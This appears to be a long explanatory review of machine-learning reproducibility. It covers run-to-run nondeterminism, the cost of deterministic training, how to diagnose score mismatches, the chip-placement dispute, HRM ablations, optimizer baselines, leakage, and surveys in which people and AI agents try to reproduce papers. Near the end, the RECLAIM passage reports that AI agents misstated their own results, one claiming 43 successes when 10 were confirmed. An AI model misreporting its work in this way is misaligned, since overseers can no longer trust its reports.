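Much of this variation is luck on the particular test images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* found that standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks differ little from run to run in accuracy on the wider population of images from which the test sets were drawn. If one seed scores 0.3 points higher than another, its network is therefore probably not 0.3 points better on new images. Anyone retraining the model still has to allow for the spread, because the published score includes the same kind of luck.

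### Language models and changing batch sizes

*Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) found the same problem at a larger scale, in language models. Every run had a seed and drew its random numbers in a documented order, but reruns still differed in prediction error by up to about 0.02 nats. In less stable settings, the arithmetic could determine whether training stalled.

A trained model can also give different answers to the same request. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. The main cause is the load on the server, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025). A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware groups its additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The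 AI company Thinking Machines argued in September 2025 that the usual explanation, threads finishing in a random order, is rarely correct when a model is only generating text.

Calculations that do not depend on batch size solve this but reduce throughput (text processed per second). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports identical outputs over 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model, with throughput about 61.5% lower. Later engineering cut the loss to about 34%. Another system, LLM-42, checks and redoes outputs only for requests that need an exact repeat, so the slowdown depends on how many requests need one.

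In reinforcement learning, variation in generated text affects retraining because the model learns from answers it has just written. Usually one program generates the answers and another updates the weights. If the two round differently, the model is trained on text from a slightly different model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) traced part of this gap to the number of processors that share each calculation, and removed that part by adding numbers in a fixed, tree-shaped order. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) also aims for identical results when the two programs divide the model differently.

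### What each control fixes, and what it costs

Fixing the random seeds takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it. But the arithmetic can still vary between runs, and for a network of any size, that variation alone may be enough to produce the full spread of scores.

Most training libraries have a setting for **deterministic operations**, which forbids calculations whose order can vary and turns off the speed tests that choose between methods. Summers and Dinneen put the slowdown at about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues measured 1% to 111% more processor time across ten common image networks, depending on the network and the graphics card. Their worst case, a small test network with large filters on an old card, took 7.46 times as long as normal. For language models, *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic version of attention, the operation that relates words to one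 another, lowers throughput by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling method makes the slowest part up to 1.28 times as fast.

A setting meant to make runs repeatable may not affect every part of the program. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training software, warns that the software's two main switches do not cover some custom code for the model DeepSeek-V4. Two pieces of that code still made runs differ with both switches on. The configuration that repeated exactly needs so much memory that it works only on short texts, and AMD calls it "a correctness harness, not a training recipe". vLLM's *Reproducibility* page likewise tells users to uninstall a fast attention library before trying to repeat a reinforcement-learning run exactly.

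**Pinned software** means using the same version of every library, usually by saving the whole software environment as a container that others can run. A new version can add numbers in a different order even if the training script hasn't changed. Pinning doesn't directly slow training, but it rules out later improvements, and old libraries may not run on new processors.

**The same type and number of processors** is often the hardest condition for an outsider to meet. A deterministic setting guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine. According to AMD, changing the number of graphics processors, or how they divide the model, can change the numbers even if everything else stays fixed. For some models, such as ResNets, it can change the training procedure as well as the rounding. ResNets rescale their internal values using averages over the batch, and each processor normally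 averages only over its own share, so moving from two processors to one changes how those averages are calculated.

Donaghy and colleagues removed the dependence on hardware by making every type of processor add in the same order and round the same way. They also made the order of the training data independent of the number of processors. With 16-bit numbers, their software ran 12.2 times slower than a standard set-up on one eight-processor machine, so they trained with 8-bit numbers, which reduced the slowdown to between 5 and 7 times. The resulting model differed by about 0.2 nats from a 16-bit version trained with standard software, ten times the difference between reruns in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights*. This approach suits training new models better than checking old results, because applying it to a published recipe changes the arithmetic that produced the published score.

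### When identical bits are worth having

The best argument for exact repeats is that they make errors easy to find. If two runs should match in every bit, any mismatch is a sign that something is wrong, whereas a small difference between ordinary runs could be a fault or just noise. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system used at ByteDance that compares two training runs operation by operation and reports the first difference. It diagnosed more than twenty faults in production, including silent data corruption that existing checks had missed, and cut debugging from days to minutes.

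The same idea works on a small scale. Someone who has reorganised a data loader can run a few hundred training steps with the old and new versions, keeping everything else fixed. If the resulting weights are identical, the change was almost certainly harmless. Exact repeats can also let a third party confirm that a released model came from the stated data and code, which was the purpose of OPEN-1B.

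None of this makes an exact repeat good evidence for a method. Like re-scoring, it gives back a lucky seed's score unchanged.

*Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports a result that depends on the seed. It studies grids of cells that learn a shared rule for growing a picture. When all the cells updated at the same time during training, the flower picture passed the quality test with only one seed of five, and the heart with two. When the cells updated at different times, both pictures passed with all five seeds. An exact repeat of the one successful flower run would have made the two training methods look equally reliable.

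*An algorithmic framework for the optimization of deep neural networks architectures* (2023) treats the seed as one more setting to tune. When it tried 80 seeds on its best forecasting models, the error rose to as much as twice the tuned result on one dataset and five times on another. Tuning the seed may be acceptable for someone who only wants a working forecaster, provided that the search doesn't use the test data, but the tuned score is very weak evidence for the method.

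In an independent retraining, it makes sense to vary the seed when judging the published claim and to aim for bit-identical results when looking for a fault. Coakley and Gundersen combined the two by using deterministic settings for every run while varying the seed, so anyone with the same set-up could repeat a single odd run. They also checked that one pass of training gave the same result on different machines in their cluster.

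Whether to make every run deterministic depends on how much it slows training. If it adds 50% to the training time, ten deterministic runs take as long as fifteen ordinary ones, and the five extra seeds are usually more useful for judging a claim. A reasonable compromise is to record every seed, use the deterministic setting for short tests, and turn it off for long runs.

Using one seed for both the new method and its baseline also removes less of the luck from the comparison than intended. If changing the last digit of one weight is enough to scatter the results, changing the method almost certainly is too. For the same reason, the original seed is unlikely to reproduce the published score exactly on different hardware. It may at least give the same initial weights, which matters for a network like LeNet5 that sometimes fails to train at all.

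## Diagnosing a mismatch, and errors that a match can hide

Suppose an outside team trains ResNet-20 with five seeds and gets an average error of 10.4%, while the paper reports 8.75%. Runs of this network usually differ by a few tenths of a point, so the published score fails the prediction-interval test and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The experiments differ somehow, and the cause could be a mistake in the paper, a mistake by the team, or something neither side controlled, such as an updated library.

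### An order for the checks

Retraining again and again with small changes is an expensive way to find the cause. It makes more sense to begin with the checks that clear the largest part of the experiment:

1. Re-score the released weights with the team's own evaluation script. This tests the script, the test pictures and their preparation together.
2. Retrain the baseline, here a plain network of the same depth. It shares its data, schedule, software and hardware with ResNet-20.
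3. Compare training curves, which plot the loss or error as training goes on, and find where the new curve leaves the published one.
4. Check each component against a figure in the paper. ResNet-20 should have about 270,000 weights, so a network with 290,000 contains something extra.
5. Change one item of the recipe at a time, starting with any on which the paper and the code disagree.
6. Ask the authors, and send them the curves and logs with the question.

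| Check | Result | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | published score comes back | training |
| Re-scoring | a different score | the evaluation, or a mix-up in the released weights |
| Baseline | only the new method falls short | the new method's code and settings |
| Baseline | both fall short | data, schedule, software or hardware |
| Baseline | baseline beats its published score | the paper's tuning of the baseline |
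| Curves | apart from the first steps | labels, initial weights or data preparation |
| Curves | apart once the learning rate drops | the schedule |
| Curves | lower training error, higher test error | missing augmentation |
| One change | score returns and holds with new seeds | the item changed |

Some of these checks need very little computing. An untrained network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, so a very different loss before training suggests a mistake. People in a hurry still skip them. When Salunkhe and colleagues had AI agents reproduce papers, the agents' most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

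Changing one item at a time can miss the cause of a mismatch when there are two faults, because correcting either one alone may make no difference or even make the score worse. A team that tries ten changes may also stop at one that matches the published result by luck. It therefore needs to test any apparent fix with new seeds, and preferably against a second result from the same paper. If a change makes ResNet-20 match its published score but leaves the 32-layer network 1.5 points short, it probably isn't the real explanation.

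In the invented case, the released weights score 8.75%, so the evaluation is fine. The plain network also does worse than it should, which points to a cause the two networks share. The team's training error is lower than the published curve, while its test error is higher. This happens when a network trains on the same pictures on every pass and starts to memorise them. The team finds that its data loader never applied the random crops and mirror images, fixes it, and gets 8.8%.

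Before that discovery, the team's evidence looked just as it would have if the paper had been wrong, so a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the error is in the paper or the reproduction. The team should suspect the paper more only as other explanations are ruled out, for instance if the authors' own code and settings also give 10.4% on the right data. Even then, the authors may have uploaded the wrong version of the code, so the team could fairly conclude only that the released code and settings do not produce the published score, not that the score was false.

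### The chip-placement dispute

A long argument over a Google program shows how hard it can be to get beyond that narrow conclusion. Chip designers must decide where to put a chip's large blocks, such as its memory. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers described a reinforcement-learning program that did this in under six hours. They reported that its layouts were at least as good as those of human experts and better than those from simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that improve it.

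Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's program on other chip designs. Google had released two functions only in compiled form, so the team worked out what they did and rewrote them. Annealing and human experts generally beat the program.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego team had not run the method described in *Nature*. Their main complaint was that the team had left out pretraining, in which the program first practises on other chip designs. They compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. In the original experiments on Ariane, a public processor design, the program needed 48 hours without pretraining to approach the result it reached in six hours with pretraining. They also objected that the team had used too little computing power, stopped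 training too early and tested on outdated chip technology.

The San Diego team had some reason to skip pretraining. Google wrote in the instructions for its released code that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper, and it did not include pretraining scripts in the release. Goldie and colleagues answer that pretraining just means running the program on several designs, which the code had always allowed. The two sides also disagree about how much they consulted each other. The San Diego team had discussed the code with Google engineers since April 2022. Goldie and colleagues write that those engineers raised concerns that the team did not address, and that nobody contacted the paper's corresponding authors before publication.

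Cheng and Kahng's team then repeated the work to address most of the complaints. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the new version, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| | *Nature*, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48 hours on 20 chip blocks | none | Google's pretrained checkpoint, plus the team's own pretraining |
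| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The team also trained for twice as long as Google suggested. It kept eight processors because a later Google paper had recommended that set-up. The same paper indicated that more collecting processes made training faster but not better.

The new study began by comparing its results with Google's published result for Ariane, a check that anyone retraining a model could copy. Google had reported a proxy cost, the quantity that the program tries to reduce, of 0.787. The San Diego team got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 from Google's checkpoint, both slightly better, so it is hard to argue that the team ran the program badly. Annealing reached 0.750 on the same design. It took 11 hours on 80 processor threads, while the run from Google's checkpoint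 took 55 hours on eight graphics processors and 576 threads.

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine combinations of chip design and technology, Google's checkpoint in two, and training from scratch in one. In the finished layouts, annealing needed less wiring than Google's checkpoint in seven of the nine cases, but the checkpoint did better on a measure of missed timing targets in six. A commercial program from 2021 or earlier had the shortest wiring in eight.

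Google's researchers were partly right about pretraining. On a design made of four copies of Ariane, training from scratch failed in all three attempts, while Google's checkpoint succeeded and came close to annealing (0.707 against 0.693). But on single copies of Ariane, pretraining saved little time. Cheng and colleagues also found that, of two runs with the same seed on the same machine, one could learn and the other fail. A critic who had tried only once might have reported a failure when a second run would have succeeded.

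This leaves a fairly strong case against the claim that Google's program generally beats well-tuned annealing. That case does not extend to the numbers in *Nature*, because most of them came from private Google chip designs that outsiders cannot use. Goldie and colleagues report that another team at Google reproduced those results before the code came out. They add that *Nature* reviewed the paper again and upheld it in 2024, and that Google has used the program's layouts in several generations of its chips. Use in real chips is good evidence that the layouts work, but it does not show that annealing would have done worse. Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap for any of the criticisms, but they are judging their own work. They left out a newer version of the program, which uses a different tool for the small components, because they wanted to test the original claim. As of November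 2025, they knew of no published success by anyone outside Google.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Outsiders roughly confirmed the score of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), but not the explanation for it. The Singapore company Sapient released HRM in June 2025. The model has only 27 million weights and reportedly solved 41% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The paper attributed the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module works with a fast module that handles details.

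ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, trained and tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks, and it solved 32%. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* treats this as an approximate reproduction. That seems fair, because the public and hidden tasks may not be equally hard, and with 400 tasks in one set and 100 in the other, the nine-point gap between the two scores is only about 1.7 times its standard error. A model that had memorised the public tasks would probably have done far worse.

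ARC Prize then took the system apart, with these results on the public tasks:

- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer, the standard design behind language models, cost about five points. The transformer had as many weights as HRM, and nobody had tuned its settings.
- HRM feeds its answer back into itself to improve it. Allowing one such revision added 13 points, and raising the number of passes from one to eight doubled the score. The paper had said relatively little about this loop.
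- HRM trains on the demonstration pairs of the tasks that it will later face. With those alone, and without 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%.
- It also trains on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each task. The paper used 1,000 per task, but 300 did nearly as well.

Training on the demonstration pairs is not leakage, because the answers to the test grids stay hidden, but it does change what the score means. HRM mostly learns to solve the particular puzzles whose demonstrations it trained on, and it can't be used on a puzzle that was missing from its training. A reader who saw only the 41% might have thought it could reason much more generally.

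The two-module design may still help a little, given the five-point loss, but HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which could account for some of the gap. Later work makes the design look even less important. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025, is a single network with about 7 million weights that revises its answers in a similar way and scores about 45%.

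Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) then studied how much of the smaller model's score comes from its architecture and how much from altered copies of each puzzle and majority voting at test time. They used the released checkpoint, which is enough to study test-time steps because anyone can switch off the voting and score the model again. With HRM, the same approach would have missed that revising answers mattered more during training than during the test, because finding this out required retraining the model without the loop.

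The experiments on HRM are ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part, retrain, and measure how much the score falls. Ablations use the same method as diagnosing a mismatch, but start from a score that already matches. Anyone who reproduces a paper's score and has computing time left could usefully retrain without the part named in the title.

### Optimizers and an untuned baseline

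An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, and many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights.

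"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" reports that many earlier comparisons of new optimizers with AdamW used a weak baseline. Several papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that is twice as fast as the untuned AdamW may therefore be no faster than a tuned one.

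To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer in the same way. They varied one setting while holding the others fixed, kept any change that reduced the loss by more than 0.003, and went round the settings again until nothing helped. They then measured

speedup = D(AdamW) / D(new)

where D(new) is the number of tokens the new optimizer used to reach a given loss and D(AdamW) is the number AdamW would need to reach the same loss, according to a curve fitted to its results. If the new optimizer takes 10 billion tokens and AdamW would take 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

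No optimizer did better than 1.4. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, managed about 1.3 on the smaller models and 1.1 on the largest. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. The optimizers' ranking could also change late in training, as the learning rate fell. Anyone comparing training curves should therefore check that both runs use the same learning-rate schedule, and should not pick a winner halfway through.

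One of the claimed twofold speedups, for an optimizer called Sophia, had a less obvious cause. Its developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion weights. Anyone who reran the original code with its data loader would probably have got the published speedup again, even after retuning AdamW.

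Unlike Wen and colleagues, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 times on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The speedup lasted only when they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for model size according to certain rules, and it quickly disappeared with the wrong rules. They suspect that poorly chosen settings on the larger models explain most of the conflict between studies.

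Their suspicion is plausible because speedups are extremely sensitive to small differences in loss. If loss falls with computation C as C^(−α), then for small changes

change in C (%) ≈ change in loss (%) / α

If α is 0.05, one of the lower published estimates, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in computation. Settings that raised a new optimizer's loss by just over 1% could then reduce its speedup from 1.4 to 1.1. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, but checked the prediction with a full search at that size only for AdamW. If the prediction was worse for Muon, their comparison was slightly biased against the new optimizer.

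Batch size also matters. A parallel study ranked Muon below two optimizers that smooth out noise, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to that study's much smaller batches, since these make training noisier. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports gains over AdamW of 1.4 to 1.7 times for Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times for SOAP in most of its tests, with no clear decline as training gets longer. The general claim of a twofold speedup therefore looks wrong, but some gain is probably real. It is still unclear whether that gain shrinks as models grow.

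Corrections like these can go unpublished. In another paper titled *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues describe a researcher who found an improperly tuned baseline in a 2024 optimizer paper but documented it only on Twitter, because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. They want machine-learning conferences to accept refutations as papers. Most conferences have no editors who can attach a correction to a published paper, so later readers may never learn that anyone objected.

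### Errors that retraining repeats

Like the fault in Sophia's data loader, other errors can go undetected even when the retrained result matches the published one exactly. If the flaw is in something that the original team and the retrainer share, both will get the same wrong number.

Leakage often goes undetected when the scores match. Suppose a tenth of the test pictures also appear in the training set, and a model gets all of those right but only 80% of the others. Its score is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80, or 82%. Anyone who trains on the same files will also get about 82%, with any seed and even with entirely new code. The two extra points disappear only when somebody removes the duplicates or tests the model on new pictures.

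*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports of leakage from 17 fields that use machine learning, affecting about 300 papers. It examines the civil-war papers mentioned earlier in detail. One error came from filling in missing values, which are common in records on countries at risk of war. Researchers often estimate these values from the ones that are present. If they do this before separating the training and test data, the estimates in one part carry information from the other. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

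To catch this, somebody had to follow the data from the raw records to the final score and check, at each step, whether the program had access to anything it would not have when making a real prediction. A retrainer can do much the same by going back to the raw data, splitting it first, and fitting every later step on the training part alone. It also helps to search for duplicates across the split and to remove any input that seems too good at predicting the answer. If the score drops sharply without that input, the next step is to check whether anyone would know its value before the event.

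A few wrong labels do little harm until models become very accurate. If 100 of 10,000 test pictures have the wrong label, a classifier that identifies every picture correctly will score 99.0%. One that scores 99.2% must be matching some of the wrong labels, perhaps because the training labels contain the same mistakes. This would hardly affect a comparison at ResNet-20's level, with 875 errors, but it could change which model ranks higher when one makes 90 errors and the other 110.

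Writing new code can reveal a bug in how a program loads its labels, as with the TinyImageNet labels that a program took from a folder name. Finding mistakes in the label file itself requires people to look at the pictures. They can estimate the error rate by labeling a random sample without seeing the existing labels. The best place to look for individual mistakes is among the pictures where several good models predict the same label and it differs from the existing one. If only the test labels are wrong, re-scoring the models with corrected labels is enough, but errors in the training labels require retraining.

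Overuse of a test set is harder to trace to any one paper. When hundreds of teams choose their methods partly by their scores on the same 10,000 pictures, some of the winning choices will suit only those pictures. Each team may have followed the rules, and anyone who retrains the models and uses the same test set will confirm every score. Researchers can check for this by testing the models on a new set built as much like the old one as possible.

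Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 in 2018 and for ImageNet in 2019. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet pictures than on the old ones. The likelier explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder, not that years of reuse had led researchers to fit their models to the old test pictures. If they had, each improvement on the old pictures should have brought a smaller improvement on the new ones. The improvements on the new pictures were in fact larger, and the models stayed in nearly the same order. For these two benchmarks, reusing the test pictures mattered much less than people had reasonably feared.

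A retraining also repeats any unrealistic assumption in an experiment's design. Schaeffer and colleagues' *Position* paper gives the example of "model collapse", the prediction that language models will rapidly get worse as they learn from text written by earlier models. The experiments behind it trained each new model only on the previous model's output. Later studies, some by Schaeffer and colleagues, kept the real text and added the generated text to it, and found little or no decline. Repeating the original experiments unchanged would confirm their results, because those results follow from the assumption. A retraining has to change the assumption to test whether the prediction applies to models that people actually build.

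## How many published results survive the check

Several groups have tried to reproduce machine-learning papers in bulk, and their headline success rates range from 8% to 86%. Much of the variation comes from how each group chose its papers, how much of the authors' material it used, and what it counted as a successful reproduction.

### Two surveys by hand

Edward Raff's survey, reported in The Gradient, is the larger of the two. He tried to reproduce 255 papers published up to 2017 and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). All his attempts were reimplementations, and he left out papers by people he knew. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues write in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* that he counted a paper as reproduced if he could support 75% of its claims, though it is unclear how he evaluated each claim.

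Some of the 162 successes had help from the authors, who answered his questions by email in 22 cases. If those 22 papers are all among the 255, and none would have been reproduced without the answers, the success rate from the text alone is 140 of 255, or 55%.

Raff considers his figure a lower bound, because specialists in other areas might succeed where he failed. He could not reproduce any of the Bayesian or fairness papers he tried, but he doesn't conclude that those fields are irreproducible. Gundersen and colleagues think the figure is probably too high, since Raff picked papers that suited his own software library and got better with practice. Both views can be right, because the best-qualified person for each paper might reproduce more of them than Raff did, and an ordinary reader might reproduce fewer.

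For a survey published in 2025, Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22. They used the authors' code where it existed but never wrote to the authors, reasoning that the documentation should be enough.

The reproducers defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset. They counted a paper as a success if every experiment they completed led to the original conclusion, and as a partial success if only some did.

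| Authors shared | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The headline rates of 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone are generous because they count partial successes as passes. One partial success was a paper with 68 experiments, of which the team completed about eight and reproduced the result of one. Another paper was counted as a full success on the basis of one experiment out of ten. The team finished every experiment for only three papers.

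If Raff's 75% rule were applied to the completed experiments, all five partial successes would count as failures. The closest was a paper with 46 experiments, 74% of which matched. The success rate for papers with data alone would then fall from 33% to 7%, or 1 in 15.

Raff tried to reproduce papers without using their code, and found that its release was at best a weak sign that he would succeed. Gundersen and colleagues found that releasing code made an enormous difference. The two surveys can both be right. Raff's result suggests that authors who release code don't describe their methods much better than those who withhold it, but the code could still be very useful to somebody who runs it.

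Poor information about data hindered reproduction more than poor information about code. In five papers the dataset online did not match the one described, and four papers did not explain how the data had been divided. The team reproduced none of these, but it reproduced, at least in part, all four papers with unspecified seeds. Gundersen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that classified papers as reproducible or not with 91% accuracy, but they fitted it to 22 papers using 20 inputs and did not test it on new papers, so that accuracy means very little.

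### From 22 papers to 56,800

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used those two rates to estimate the reproducibility of a whole field. They used a language model to check whether 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 used open data and linked to their code. About 92% of the papers were empirical. Among these, the share with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with open data of any kind rose from 68% to 91%.

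The reproducibility estimate is a weighted sum:

estimated rate = 0.33 × (share with open data only) + 0.86 × (share with code and open data)

2014: 0.33 × 57% + 0.86 × 11% ≈ 28%

2024: 0.33 × 27% + 0.86 × 64% ≈ 64%

The whole estimated increase comes from multiplying the growth in authors' sharing by the gap between two reproduction rates measured on 22 papers. Nobody reproduced any of the 56,800 papers for this estimate. Coakley and colleagues call their results approximations and give a confidence interval for them. Six out of seven is compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 97%, and five out of fifteen with 15% to 58%. The table shows how much the estimate changes under different assumptions.

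| Assumption | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 28% | 64% |
| Both rates at the bottom of their intervals | 14% | 35% |
| Both rates at the top | 44% | 78% |
| Partial successes count as failures | 12% | 48% |
| Papers with private data left out of the total | 42% | 70% |
| Papers with code and data pass 25% of the time | 22% | 25% |

The published version includes papers with private data in the total, though they have no chance of passing. Leaving them out shrinks the rise from 36 points to 28. The last row uses the 25% figure from a survey, cited by Gundersen and colleagues, of eight language-processing papers with open code and data. With that figure the rise almost disappears, but two papers out of eight is no sounder a basis than six out of seven.

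The 86% figure may also no longer apply. In 2014 only about one paper in nine came with both code and data, so the authors who shared them were volunteers and probably more careful than most. By 2024 most authors shared both. However, the language model checked only for a link in the text, not for working code behind it, and Iversen and colleagues found code for every result they traced in just 8% of recent papers. Gundersen's papers were also unusually highly cited, averaging about 4,500 citations each.

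There is good evidence that sharing has increased, and the rate of reproduction probably rose with it, but the 64% figure is close to a guess.

### AI agents on 100 papers

AI agents have made it possible to check far more papers. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents one attempt at each of 100 NeurIPS papers, which they grouped by what each paper's authors had released. DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed best overall.

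| Authors released | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best rate of any agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 14 of 34 (41%) | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to retrain | 9 of 33 (27%) | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to reimplement | 4 of 33 (12%) | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of each kind of paper, unlike NeurIPS. Of the 687 papers Salunkhe and colleagues classified, 33% came with everything, 44% lacked weights and 13% lacked code. When the benchmark results are weighted to match these proportions, DeepSeek's overall rate is about 30%.

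These results support part of the reasoning behind the 56,800-paper estimate. Across all four agents, 22% of runs succeeded when the authors had released code and 10% when they hadn't. Both rates are much lower than the earlier 86% and 33%, but the ratio between them, a little over two to one, is similar. Code therefore seems to help by a similar proportion on recent papers, though the absolute rates shouldn't be carried over.

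The low rates are partly due to the agents. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest agents can do. The failed runs also ended early, after using an average of 29% of their computing budget. The agents' own reports sometimes overstated their success and sometimes understated it. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the auditor, another language model, confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek reported 19 and had 27 confirmed. Human graders who hadn't seen the auditor's verdicts scored the same runs and agreed with it fairly well on which had succeeded (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

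### Two audits of ICML 2026

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried to reproduce the 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks (orals) from 23,918 submissions. Its system downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with each of the paper's claims. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article about the audit, reports that SAI completed runs for 105 papers. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of those papers, and more than 80% in only 8.

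SAI reproduced 28–30% of the claims in the median paper, counting as failures any experiments that it never started, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Excluding those experiments raises the median to between 42% and 50%, depending on how many checkable claims a paper must have to be included. The median is 42% for papers with at least three. Missing or unfinished tests therefore account for a large part of the shortfall, but in a typical paper, more than half of the claims that SAI tested still did not reproduce.

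The denominator is uncertain too. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts the same 34 and 8 out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The strict rate is similar either way, at 8% with 105 papers and 9% with 92. But 程 also describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, while the audit established only that SAI reproduced 40% or less of their claims.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the research site AlphaXiv organised a much broader check of the same conference. In their Open Reproductions challenge, volunteers pointed coding agents at any accepted paper and published a logbook of what happened. It ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026, and Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 people who applied $20 each in computing credit. An automated judge graded the logbooks. The results, as summarised from Abid, in *What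 We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, were:

- 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers.
- 51% of the papers had at least one claim that the judge accepted as verified.
- 266 papers, or 12%, were fully reproduced.
- 23% had at least one claim that was falsified or contested.
- 242 papers, or 11%, got conflicting results from different teams.

The 12% looks worse than it is because a paper with many claims has many chances to miss one. The challenge extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. If each claim had a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, only about 19% of papers with 16 claims would pass on all of them.

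The conflicting results are perhaps the most useful finding, because they reflect the reliability of the checkers as well as the papers. Teams disagreed on 11% of papers, with an average of about three logbooks per paper across the whole set. The share must be higher among papers that more than one team attempted, since a paper with a single logbook can't produce a conflict. One agent's verdict on one paper therefore calls for considerable caution.

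Some logbooks reproduced little of the paper's experiment. For example, jighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, measured whether a model solves more problems when it gets several attempts at each, as a stand-in for testing claims about better reasoning. This did not require a graphics processor, access to a model's weights or any training. The logbook lists two "toy-scale" results and no verified ones, which seems fair.

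### How good are the strongest agents?

A failed run is evidence against a paper only if the agent would probably have succeeded on a sound one. Benchmarks of the agents give some idea of how likely that is.

Agents now do very well at rerunning code that is known to work. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, which consists of papers with such code. Reproducing a paper without its code is much harder. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues gave agents this task for 20 papers from ICML 2024. They split each paper into small steps, each with its own grading criterion, so agents could earn partial credit.

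PaperBenchX, which the company UniPat AI released in October 2026, applies a similar kind of grading to 93 tasks in 12 scientific fields. The tasks are simulations in specialist software, such as the design of phone antennas, and not the training of machine-learning models, but the agents are far stronger than RECLAIM's. 黄 (2026), in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*, gives these scores for some of the ten set-ups:

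| Agent | Tasks fully reproduced, of 93 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 11 and 12, in some order |
| Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 | 7 each |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 5 |
| HY3 | 2 |

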